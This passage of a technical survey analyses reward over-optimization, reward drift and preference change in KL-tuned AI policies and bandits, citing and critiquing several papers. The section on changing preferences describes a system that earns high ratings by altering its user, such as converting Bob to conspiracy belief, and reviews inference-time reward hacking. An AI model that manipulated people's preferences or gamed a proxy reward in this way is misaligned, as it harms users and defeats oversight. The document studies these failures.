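These derivations don't depend on why $s$ and $r$ differ. Most published theory on KL-limited policies concerns the error from estimating a fixed reward with limited data, rather than drift or misspecification. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that the loss against the best KL-limited policy is at most $\beta$ times the mean squared error of the estimate, averaged over a policy that lies between the estimated and the true optimum. The gradual argument above gives half this bound. With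 $n$ ratings, the mean squared error of an average falls as $1/n$, so the loss does too. Earlier analyses, which didn't use the penalty, gave $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, coming within 0.01 of the optimum at $\beta=10$ takes about 1,000 ratings instead of 10,000.

Their lower bound shows that some problems need a number of ratings proportional to $\beta$ when the required accuracy is high enough. Optimizing harder against an imprecise estimate can therefore require more data. If the reward has drifted by $\varepsilon$, the squared error of an estimate from $n$ old ratings is roughly $1/n+\varepsilon^2$, so with a drift of 0.1, collecting more than a few hundred ratings of each answer improves the estimate little.

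Their algorithm also depends on a condition that drift can break. It first collects enough ratings of the reference policy's answers to bring the error of every reward estimate below $1/\beta$. The policies tilted by the estimated and true rewards then give every answer similar probabilities, so ratings of one policy's answers are informative about the other's. At $\beta=40$, the error must stay below 0.025, so a drift larger than that is enough to violate the condition.

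The first stage requires the reference policy to cover the possible answers well. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement by using deliberately optimistic reward estimates. If an answer's estimate is too high, the policy tries the answer and the new rating corrects the estimate. The regret against the KL-limited optimum then grows only with $\beta\log T$ for a given class of reward functions. The proof assumes a fixed reward and requires the estimates to stay above the true reward. If an answer's reward rises after its last rating, it can exceed even an optimistic estimate, so the result does not carry over to a changing reward without some way of discarding old ratings.

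### Fixed errors in the reward and early stopping

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study it for a fixed proxy reward that differs from the true reward. This is ordinary misspecification, but an outdated reward can serve as the proxy. They generated gridworlds and random and tree-shaped decision problems, drew pairs of rewards, and optimized mixtures of the two at increasing strength. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased.

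They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, discounted for time. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and expected reward is a linear function on it. An optimizer that always increases the proxy reward as steeply as possible moves in a straight line until it hits a face and has to turn. After each turn it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, and its new direction may reduce the true reward. In the example with 1000 responses, the turn comes when the policy has no answers worth 0.5 left to replace.

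The angle between the proxy and true rewards measures how much they differ, once any parts that don't affect how policies rank are removed. If the angle is at most $\theta$, the true reward is certain to rise as long as the proxy reward gained per unit of distance exceeds $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector. Stopping when the gain fell below that level prevented the Goodhart drop in every experiment. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

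The same rule is easy to derive for a drift of at most $\varepsilon$ per action. As $\beta$ rises, the policy gains stale reward at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(s)$, and the worst possible drift takes away $\varepsilon$ times the average distance of $s$ from its mean. More strength is therefore certain to help as long as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(s)}{\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}\big|s-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[s]\big|}>\varepsilon .$$

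In the 1000-response example, the left side stays above 0.15 until $\beta$ is about 17. If no response has drifted by more than 0.15, tuning up to that strength cannot have added to the loss, whichever responses drifted. With two actions, the left side is always half the old lead, so the condition reduces to the rule that a drift below half the lead is harmless.

The cautious choice also depends on how the error is measured. Karwowski and colleagues show that when the true reward lies within a given angle of the proxy, the policy with the best worst-case reward maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on the part of the policy that points away from the proxy. If instead every action's reward may have fallen by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst case for any policy is its stale reward minus $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is the same for every policy, the greedy policy has the highest guaranteed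 reward, although, as the two-action case showed, it doesn't have the smallest guaranteed loss.

A company can also optimize without retraining, by generating several answers and choosing among them. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse this for a fixed, misspecified proxy in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The simplest method, best-of-$n$, returns whichever of $n$ answers has the highest proxy score. In the example with 1000 responses, where the old favourite's reward has fallen, the current reward is 0.53 for $n=1$, 0.69 for 10, 0.76 for 35, 0.72 for 100 and 0.29 for 1000. The best value, 0.76, is higher than the 0.68 from tilting because best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the answers, so the favourite's large lead under the old reward gives it no extra weight.

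In a softer version, the system picks among the $n$ answers at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. Khalaf and colleagues find that the best strength is where the covariance of the true reward and the proxy score is zero, the same condition as for tilting. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves for this point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. This calibration also goes out of date when the true reward drifts. In April, when the stale reward was still the true one, the covariance was a variance, so HedgeTune would have returned the greatest strength available. Only fresh ratings would show that the best strength had since fallen.

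One experiment compared best-of-$n$ with a softer version on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a proxy that matched the true reward except at the top of its range, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when the mismatch affected only the top 5 per cent of responses, the softer version with a well-chosen strength earned about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-$n$ from $n\approx50$ upwards. The mismatch was built in, but it reasonably imitates drift that lowers the true reward of the responses the old reward ranked highest. A later section covers measurements of over-optimization with trained reward models.

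The paper also includes a theorem that the true reward, as a function of strength, is either monotone or has exactly one turning point, but this does not hold for every bounded true reward, as the theorem claims. If we add to the 1000 responses one that the reference policy gives once in ten billion draws, and whose stale and current rewards are both 1.2, the policy's current reward rises, falls and rises again. At $\beta=40$ the added response has little effect and the current reward is still about 0.03, but at $\beta=120$ the policy gives that response almost every time. The error in the proof is that it treats as fixed a function that changes with the strength. For tilting and best-of-$n$, the theorem does hold if the true reward has a single peak as a function of the proxy score. With drift there's no particular reason to expect a single peak, since people can come to dislike some highly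 rated answers and not others.

### Objectives that change

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) covers both kinds of error. Its proposition on what Gans calls Goodhart amplification deals with ordinary misspecification. The learned reward is a weighted sum of true quality, with weight $\alpha$, and a spurious feature such as a confident tone, with weight $1-\alpha$. The tuned policy then favours both quality and the spurious feature, and does so more strongly as $\beta$ rises.

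The proposition describes the tuned policy but doesn't say that quality falls. By the covariance formula, quality changes with strength at the rate

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{quality},\text{feature}).$$

If the feature is unrelated to quality among the reference policy's answers, the covariance stays at zero and harder optimization still improves quality, but more slowly. Harder optimization lowers quality once good answers have sufficiently less of the feature than bad ones.

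A separate theorem in Gans is closer to drift. Each answer has scores on several criteria, and the reward is their weighted average. Training uses one set of weights and users later apply another. If a tenth of the total weight moves from thoroughness to brevity, no answer's reward changes by more than 0.1, so the greedy policy loses at most 0.2. According to the theorem, a sufficiently strongly tuned policy earns less under the new weights than a system that looks at them and picks the best available answer. But a policy that gives every answer some chance falls short of that system at any tuning strength, including zero, so the theorem doesn't establish that stronger tuning increases the shortfall. Whether it does again depends on the covariance.

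He advises weaker tuning when objectives may change and choosing among many answers at the time of use is impractical. The guarantees above don't support this as a general rule, but they do support it when the reference policy already gives good answers often, or when the change is likely to lower the reward for answers that tuning makes more likely.

### Tuning while the environment changes

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) is the work that deals with drift directly. It is a benchmark for software agents that reuse learned procedures on websites that have since changed. Its theoretical part studies a policy that re-estimates rewards and transitions from a sliding window of recent episodes, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and tilts a fixed reference policy, which stands for the procedures already learned, by the result. The error combines drift with noise from limited data.

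The regret compares each episode with the KL-limited optimum of that episode. Over $T$ episodes it is at most of order

$$T^{2/3}(V_T+1)^{1/3}$$

up to logarithms, where the budget $V_T$ covers changes in both rewards and transitions. The window must be chosen with knowledge of the budget. This is the same dependence on $T$ as for bandits without any penalty. The stated rate hides all fixed factors, including the strength of tuning, so it cannot say whether a weaker policy would lose less.

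A rough calculation for a bandit with $K$ actions suggests that it would. With a window of $w$ rounds, the mean squared error from noise under the policy's own choices is about $K/w$, so noise costs about $\beta K/w$ a round. Staleness costs about $wV_T$ in total, as before. The sum is smallest at a window of about $\sqrt{\beta KT/V_T}$, and the regret against the KL-limited optimum is then of order

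$$\sqrt{\beta K V_T T}.$$

This is a heuristic estimate, not a theorem, because it ignores constants and assumes that the policy changes little within a window. With two actions, 1000 rounds and a budget of 2, it gives a regret of 63 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=(T/KV_T)^{1/3}$, about 6.3 here, it gives a regret of 159 with a window of 79 rounds, both the same as for the bandit without a penalty. For larger $\beta$, the rate for the bandit without a penalty applies, and optimizing harder no longer raises the order of the worst-case regret.

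## When the policy itself changes the reward

The regret theorems for changing rewards assume that the reward path is fixed before the first round. In the bandit problem of Besbes and colleagues, the environment is a $K\times T$ table of mean rewards whose variation stays within $V_T$, and the worst case is taken over all such tables. The policy chooses which entries to collect but cannot alter them. This fits a user who learns to program from a course, regardless of what her assistant does, but it fits less well if she learns from the assistant. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, call change endogenous when the learner's own actions cause it, as when repeated recommendations alter a user's tastes, and exogenous otherwise.

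### What still holds

Let $r_t(a)$ now mean the reward that action $a$ would bring in round $t$, given everything the policy has done so far. The bound of $2\ell V_T$ for a lag still holds, because its proof only adds and subtracts rewards on the path that occurred, whatever caused them. The lower bounds also hold, since a path that doesn't react to the policy is a special case. The upper bounds for learning from noisy ratings need to be rechecked, because their proofs average over the noise along one fixed path, and a path that reacts to the policy also depends on the noise.

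When the policy changes the reward, the variation $V_T$ depends on the policy. A company therefore can't measure how much its users' preferences moved last year under one assistant and use the result as the budget for a different one. The oracle also acts on the reward path that the policy produced, so dynamic regret doesn't account for any better path that another policy would have produced.

### A taste that follows the policy

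Suppose the assistant can either write the code for the user or give her hints so that she writes it herself. At the start she rates code 0.5 and hints 0.4. Each round of code raises her rating of code by 0.001 and lowers her rating of hints by 0.004, and each round of hints moves each rating by the same amount in the opposite direction. Her ratings stop moving once one style has had 100 more rounds than the other.

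| Over 1000 rounds | Always code | Always hints |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in round 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward from round 101 on | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Variation of the path | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dynamic regret on its own path | 0 | 1 |
| Total reward | 595 | 780 |

A greedy policy picks code in round 1, and code remains the better choice in every later round on the resulting path. The policy therefore has zero dynamic regret at any lag, and its ratings rise. But it earns 185 less than the policy that always gives hints, which has larger dynamic regret because code was the better choice in the first 20 rounds of its own path.

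A short trial would not reveal the mistake. After 50 rounds, code has earned a total of 26.2 and hints 24.9. Hints have the higher total only after 68 rounds.

### When stronger optimization speeds up the drift

Users can also tire of what they get. Suppose style A's reward starts at 0.7 and B's at 0.6, and each round A's reward falls by 0.004 times the probability that the policy picks A. The company tunes the policy to the starting rewards and leaves it unchanged for 100 rounds.

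| Optimization strength $\beta$ | 0 | 8.5 | 22 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of picking A | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Drift after 100 rounds | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Loss in round 100 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Dynamic regret over 100 rounds | 2.5 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| Total reward | 60.0 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 49.8 |

If A had lost 0.4 whatever the assistant did, going from an even split to the greedy policy would have doubled the loss in round 100, from 0.15 to 0.30. Here it multiplies the loss by six, because the stronger policy picks the worse style more often and has also made it worse. The covariance formula for the effect of more strength gains a second term:

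$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[r_\beta]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r_\beta,s)+\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}\Big[\frac{dr_\beta}{d\beta}\Big].$$

The new term is how much the reward itself changes as the policy becomes stronger. It is negative for users who tire of a style and positive for users who get used to it. The company can't estimate it from ratings of old answers, even recent ratings, and has to deploy policies of different strengths to see how users react.

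### Policy regret

The usual definition of static regret compares the learner's action in each round with an alternative but leaves the history unchanged. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another. A learner could even get a small regret by finding and repeating an action that ruins all later rewards, since every alternative would then look equally bad.

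Their alternative, policy regret, lets the environment respond to the comparison sequence. Write $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the reward in round $t$ after a whole sequence of actions. Against constant actions, policy regret is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a,\dots,a)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

For the assistant that always writes code, this is 185.

No learner can keep policy regret small in general. Suppose a learner chooses some action first with probability $p > 0$, and every later reward is 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't. The learner then loses about $pT$ in expectation compared with always playing a different action, and nothing it does after the first round helps. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all actions are equally good in every round.

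The result is better if the environment has a limited memory, so that rewards depend only on the current action and the last $m$. Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary bandit algorithm by making it repeat each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and giving it only the block's average reward. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block still carry the effects of the previous action. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

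$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau ,$$

provided that $\tau$ exceeds $m$. For the ordinary bandit this gives a rate of $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms.

In the example with code and hints, 200 rounds of one style remove the effect of anything earlier, so the same proof works with $m=200$. But with $T=1000$ the last two terms add up to at least 894, so the guarantee provides almost no information. The method is still sensible because it would try each style long enough for the user to adapt before evaluating it.

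The comparison with a constant action has the same weakness as static regret when tastes also change for outside reasons. The method also extends to comparison sequences that switch between actions. Policy regret is harder to keep low in games. According to *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), doing so takes too much data if the opponent has unlimited memory, changes how it reacts over time, or faces a learner with an exponentially large set of policies.

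*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves a $\sqrt T$ rate for policy regret, with a matching lower bound, when the opponent remembers a limited number of past policies and responds smoothly to them. The algorithm keeps each policy for a stretch of episodes but drops it early if the data are inconsistent with the model behind it. The result extends to memory that fades geometrically. The opponent's response rule must stay fixed, so the theorem does not cover a user who reacts to the assistant and is also changing for reasons unrelated to it.

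### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, write the rewards and transitions as functions of the deployed policy. Let $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ be the value of following policy $\pi$ in the environment produced by deploying $\pi'$. A performatively optimal policy maximizes $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$, the value in its own environment. A policy $\pi$ is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher value in the environment that $\pi$ produces.

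In their example there are two actions, and a policy plays action $a$ with probability $\theta$. Action $a$ then earns $1/2-\epsilon\theta$ and action $b$ earns $1/2+\epsilon\theta$. Always playing $b$ is stable and earns $1/2$ a step, while playing $a$ a quarter of the time earns $1/2+\epsilon/8$. If each policy is measured against the rewards it produces, the stable policy has no dynamic regret. The better policy has a regret of $\epsilon/8$ in every step, because always playing $b$ under the same rewards would earn $1/2+\epsilon/4$. In the example with code and hints, both constant policies are stable once the user has adapted, and starting from her first ratings leads to the worse one.

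Retraining looks for stable policies, because each time it optimizes for the environment that the last policy left behind. Whether it settles down depends on the strength of optimization, which a short calculation for a bandit shows. Suppose rewards respond at once to the policy, and shifting a share $x$ of its probability between actions moves no reward by more than $\kappa x$. If two successive reward estimates differ by at most $\Delta$, the tilted policies built on them differ by a share of at most $\beta\Delta/2$, so the next two estimates differ by at most $\kappa\beta\Delta/2$. If

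$$\beta<\frac{2}{\kappa},$$

each retraining therefore changes the policy less than the one before, and the process converges to a stable policy.

Above that strength, the policy may never settle. Suppose users prefer whichever of two styles they get less, so that A earns $0.55-0.1\theta$ and B earns $0.45+0.1\theta$ when the policy picks A with probability $\theta$. Here $\kappa=0.1$ and the threshold is 20. The greedy policy switches style at every retraining and loses 0.1 in every round, however often the company retrains. Weakening the optimization below the threshold removes the loss, because the policy then settles at an even split, where both styles earn 0.5.

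Mandal and colleagues prove convergence for whole environments with a quadratic penalty in place of the KL penalty. Their sufficient condition is that the penalty weight exceeds a threshold that grows with how sensitive the rewards and transitions are to the policy. With one state, a discount factor of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.01, the weight must exceed 2,400, while the total discounted reward is at most 10. A penalty that large would leave the policy close to random.

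A stable policy can still be bad. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first algorithm that reaches the performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. It deploys slightly different policies, compares their rewards and moves in the better direction, so its estimates include the environment's reaction. The guarantee again requires the penalty to outweigh that reaction, and it covers only the optimum of the penalized problem. It also assumes that the environment has fully responded when the rewards are measured. In the example with code and hints, a comparison after 50 rounds would move the policy in the wrong direction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows for slow responses, but its method aims for a stable policy.

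### Regret bounds for influence that fades

Two recent results bound regret against the best sequence of actions, evaluated on the states that sequence would itself produce. Both use the model from *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025). Each action changes a hidden state, such as the user's taste, and the reward depends jointly on the current action and that state. The state follows fixed linear rules, and the effect of each action fades geometrically.

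Choi and colleagues' algorithm tries random actions for $H$ rounds, estimates how past actions affect rewards, and then follows the best plan under that estimate. Exploring adds about $H$ to the regret, and an estimation error of about $1/\sqrt H$ adds $T/\sqrt H$ over the remaining rounds. These two terms balance at $H=T^{2/3}$, so the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Hwang and colleagues lower the regret to order $\sqrt T$ by learning and planning in blocks. The first rounds of each block clear the effects of earlier blocks, and the algorithm treats the block as one large action with a nearly constant reward.

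The bound gets much worse when influence fades slowly. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, the hidden state keeps 30 per cent of its displacement from one round to the next in the fast case and at most 95 per cent in the slow case. For three-dimensional actions, and ignoring logarithms, their formula gives a factor in front of $\sqrt T$ that is more than 30 times as large in the slow case. Their algorithm earned more than explore-then-commit in both cases. The analysis also assumes that the learner can find the best block exactly, although they show that choosing the best sequence is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known.

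The two results don't cover the user with code and hints, whose ratings stay at the level the assistant's behavior has produced until it changes style. They also contain no variation budget, because the rules that govern the hidden state never change.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

Every benchmark so far adds up the ratings the user gives at the time. In the example, the 780 for hints comes mostly from ratings by a user whom the hints have already changed. Only a user accustomed to hints prefers them. If her first ratings counted throughout, code would earn 500 over 1000 rounds and hints 400. If the ratings of a user accustomed to code counted, code would earn 600 and hints 0.

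Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward decision process adds the person's "cognitive state" to the state of the environment. The system's actions can change both, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one earns −100 the first time, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each given at the time of the step, will always convert him if there are more than two steps. If doing nothing earns 0, leaving Bob alone for 1000 steps has a policy regret of 99,800.

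The example with hints has the same structure, with a small loss at first and higher ratings from a changed person later. The difference is that most people approve of learning and disapprove of indoctrination. Carroll and colleagues note that a new story attached to the same mathematics can reverse one's judgment, so the formal model alone doesn't determine the right objective. They compare eight:

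| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's in each round | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every round | Ignores all earlier wishes |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping anyone develop further |
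| Constrained real-time | The current ones, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The current ones, one step ahead | Permits clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Dynamic regret on the realized path is closest to the myopic objective, since it compares actions one round at a time. Policy regret and performative optimality correspond to real-time reward if the ratings are current.

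The case for current preferences is that the person who lives through a moment has the strongest claim to judge it. Judging by initial ratings can be cruel. Derek, in another of the paper's examples, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized his initial ratings would push him into that life and keep him there, where he would rate each step −10. The same objective would have the system convert Bob again if he had started as a believer and later lost interest.

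A system can earn high current ratings by changing the person who gives them. Carroll and colleagues prove for a class of simple cases that if a permanent change in the person would raise the long-run average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. Planning only one step ahead avoids some of this influence but not all, because clickbait earns a high reward immediately and reduces trust later.

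Current preferences are a reasonable standard when outside factors cause preferences to change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tuning language models with dated preference data, attributes drift to external factors and treats present preferences as the ones that matter most. If the assistant may have caused the change, high current ratings are weaker evidence that it serves the user well, and comparing the user with similar users who didn't have the assistant would be more informative.

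ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It accepts a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction, and then rules out policies that another acceptable one improves on. Suppose the user would get 0.3 a round without the assistant, whatever her tastes. Always writing code passes, since she would rate code at 0.4 or higher under any of those reward functions. Always giving hints fails, because she would rate hints at 0 if she were accustomed to code. Any policy that gives hints in more than half of the rounds fails for the same reason, even though she would become accustomed to code only if the assistant kept writing it for her.

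## Simulations with a known amount of drift

Theorems on changing rewards bound how fast the worst-case loss grows, but their constants are often too large to tell a company what it would actually lose. For example, in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) analyse a policy that restarts the bandit algorithm MOSS at regular intervals. Its worst-case regret has the best possible order, $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, without the logarithmic factor in the bound for Rexp3, the restarting algorithm of Besbes, Gur and Zeevi. But with $K=2$ actions, a variation budget of $V_T=3$ and $T=40{,}000$ rounds, their explicit bound is about 112,000, although no policy can lose more than 40,000. The explicit bound for Rexp3 is about 8,800, but this doesn't mean that Rexp3 loses less, since both numbers depend on how tight the proofs are.

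A simulation can run both policies on the same rewards and measure what they lose at a realistic horizon. But it can't show how much real rewards drift, because its designer chooses the reward path. The designer can also give the policy the correct variation budget or tune its window to the drift, whereas a company would have to guess.

### Rexp3 on two wave-shaped paths

Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 with two actions, A and B, that each pay 0 or 1. The probabilities of a payment follow opposite waves:

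$$r_t(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin\!\Big(\frac{V_T\,\pi t}{T}\Big),\qquad r_t(B)=1-r_t(A).$$

With $V_T=3$, the rewards go through one and a half cycles, and the best action changes twice. On a second path, the same amount of movement happens in the first third of the horizon. After that, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The horizons ranged from 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, and the results for each case are averages over 20,000 runs.

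They then plotted the logarithm of the regret against the logarithm of the horizon $T$. The slope of the line estimates the exponent in the growth rate, which the theory puts at 2/3 for a fixed budget. The fitted slope for the first path was 0.70. They repeated this for budgets of $V_T=3T^p$, for which the predicted exponent is $(2+p)/3$:

| $p$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
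| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A straight line through the ten fitted exponents has a slope of about 0.35 in $p$, close to the predicted 1/3, and Besbes and colleagues take this as support for the theory. But every fitted exponent is 0.03 to 0.09 above its prediction, and the slope is 0.44 up to $p=0.5$ and only 0.21 after that.

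The measured exponent probably differs from the prediction because these horizons are short. A policy that chooses at random loses about 0.32 per round on this path, so its total loss grows in proportion to $T$. When the reward changes quickly, Rexp3 does only slightly better, so its regret grows almost as fast. The exponent should approach the prediction only at longer horizons, when Rexp3's loss per round has fallen well below 0.32.

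The last row doesn't test the theorem. At $p=0.9$ the budget $3T^{0.9}$ is larger than $T$ at every horizon simulated, although rewards between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 a round. The theorem requires a budget of at most $T/2$, which this budget meets only from about 60 million rounds. At the simulated horizons, Rexp3's formula gives a batch length of one or two rounds, so it restarts before it has learned anything and chooses almost at random, and random choice produces an exponent of 1. At $p=0.8$, the theorem's condition also fails for horizons below 7,776 rounds.

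The second path shows how much is lost to regular restarts. In a run of 5,000 rounds, nothing changes during the last 3,333, but Rexp3 still restarts every 157 rounds. A rough calculation from the algorithm's formulas gives a loss of about 24 after each restart, while Rexp3 relearns which action is better and continues to try the other one. The total is about 500 over the last 3,333 rounds. Wei and Srivastava also note that regret builds up quickly just after a restart, and they analyse a sliding window, which discards old observations more gradually.

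These results support the predicted growth of Rexp3's regret, but they aren't evidence for the lower bound, under which no policy can do better on the hardest paths. The simulated paths are smooth, and with the fixed budget of 3 the best action changes only two or three times, so a policy designed for rare switches might well have much smaller regret there.

### The case for pausing updates

Rexp3 learns continuously between restarts. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee and colleagues, argues that a learner should sometimes stop updating its policy, even while the environment keeps changing.

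Their learner divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it uses past data to forecast each action's value at the end of it. It then spends $G$ rounds gradually moving its policy toward the best one for that forecast, with a penalty that keeps the policy somewhat random. It holds the policy fixed for the remaining $N$ rounds. It collects data in both phases.

The regret bound for one interval has three parts:

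$$\underbrace{C_1\Big[\tfrac1\rho+\big(N-\tfrac1\rho\big)(1-\rho)^G\Big]}_{\text{unfinished optimization}}+\underbrace{(N+G)(C_2\delta+C_3)}_{\text{forecast error}}+\underbrace{\bar B_G+\bar B_N}_{\text{drift}} .$$

Each update removes a fraction $\rho$ of the remaining distance to the best policy for the forecast. The largest forecast error is $\delta$, and the other constants depend on the environment and the penalty. The terms $\bar B_G$ and $\bar B_N$ measure drift in the update phase and the hold phase, respectively. Each is the sum, over the rounds of its phase, of the variation since that phase began.

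For an interval of fixed length, the first part of the bound is smallest when the learner never holds, and the second part depends only on the length. Lee and colleagues prove that the bound is therefore lowest without drift if the learner updates all the time. They also prove that, with drift, some division between updating and holding makes the third part smaller than either updating or holding throughout.

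Suppose the interval lasts 10 rounds and the reward drifts by $v$ each round. The drift term is $(0+1+\dots+9)v=45v$ for a learner that always updates, and the same for one that never does. With five rounds of updates and five of holding, it is $10v+10v=20v$. The saving comes entirely from restarting the count of variation when the hold begins.

This restart is hard to justify. To bound the loss during the hold, the proof compares the policy with the best one at the moment updating stops, and it treats $\delta$ as the forecast's error at that moment. But the algorithm forecasts the reward at the end of the interval, and the reward can drift between those two moments. Measuring every round's drift from the end of the interval instead gives a total of $(10+9+\dots+1)v=55v$ in the example, however the interval is divided. The drift term then no longer depends on the hold, and the term for unfinished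 optimization is still smallest with no hold. This calculation, which is derived here and isn't in the paper, removes the theoretical advantage of pausing.

Even with the original count, the result concerns an upper bound, and a policy with a smaller upper bound can still have higher regret. The recommended hold length also depends on the assumption that variation since the start of a phase grows at most exponentially. If the growth rate and scale are the same in both phases, the drift term is lowest when the learner holds for half the interval. If the environment moves more during the update phase, the hold should be longer. A learner would have to know the drift in advance to use this rule.

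The best intuitive argument for pausing is that a learner can act on a forecast too early. Lee and colleagues describe a user who prefers one item now and will switch to another at an unknown time, so a recommender can adjust too quickly or too slowly. Suppose the switch is equally likely after any of the first nine of ten rounds, and each wrong recommendation loses 1. A recommender that raises the probability of the new item by 0.1 each round loses 3.2 on average. If it pauses at 0.5 after five rounds, it loses 4.2 on average. Pausing does better only if the switch comes after the ninth round, with a loss of 4.0 instead of 4.5.

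### What the pausing experiments tested

The abstract cites three environments as evidence that pausing earns higher rewards, but the first tests forecasting, and Lee and colleagues don't vary the length of the pause there. In this environment, a grid of 12 by 3 cells, the goal moves to a different corner after 10,000 steps. The ordinary learner failed to find the best route for the rest of the run, while the learner that used forecasts found it shortly after step 15,000. The shaded band around each curve is one standard deviation across five settings of the learning parameters.

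In the other two environments, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the learner learns to move a simulated body. The reward depends on how close the body's speed is to a target that follows a sine wave from episode to episode. The learner forecasts every 5 or 20 iterations in HalfCheetah and every 5 or 15 in Swimmer. It then updates its policy for 10 to 100 per cent of the interval between forecasts. It keeps updating its estimates of the value of actions throughout, so any pause affects only the policy.

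In most cases the learner with forecasts earned more than the standard algorithm it was built on, soft actor-critic. Lee and colleagues conclude that updating all the time "does not necessarily lead to the best average reward". This is a weaker claim than the one in the abstract, and the experiments support it only weakly:

- The error bars show half a standard deviation across 36 combinations of learning rate and two other parameters. They describe how sensitive the results are to tuning and do not isolate the variation between random seeds.
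- With an interval of 5 iterations, rounding leaves only five or six different schedules among the ten update shares. Some neighbouring points in the plots therefore come from identical schedules and differ only by chance.
- Averaging over all 36 combinations includes learning rates that may be too high. Fewer policy updates would partly make up for that, so pausing could help even if drift had nothing to do with it. A comparison of the best-tuned learner for each schedule would help to rule this out.

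### The case for updating continually

The opposing view is that a learner should always use its newest information and manage drift by limiting how far back its data go. Each round of a hold adds a round to the lag, and the worst-case loss grows with the lag. If frequent updates make the policy fit noise, the learner can average over more data or take smaller steps without ignoring a change it could already detect.

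Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*. Their learner builds a model of how the environment responds to its actions, plans with that model, and updates both the model and the policy after every episode. One version deletes all its stored data at regular intervals, and the other keeps only the most recent episodes.

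Data are dropped because a model trained on everything can become confidently wrong. Its uncertainty estimate assumes that the environment stays the same, so it shrinks as data accumulate and doesn't include the error that drift adds. Their regret bound therefore contains the same trade-off between noise and staleness as the bounds for bandits. For a fixed variation budget and a suitable choice of how much data to keep, the regret grows as $N^{3/4}$ over $N$ episodes, apart from a factor for how hard the model is to learn.

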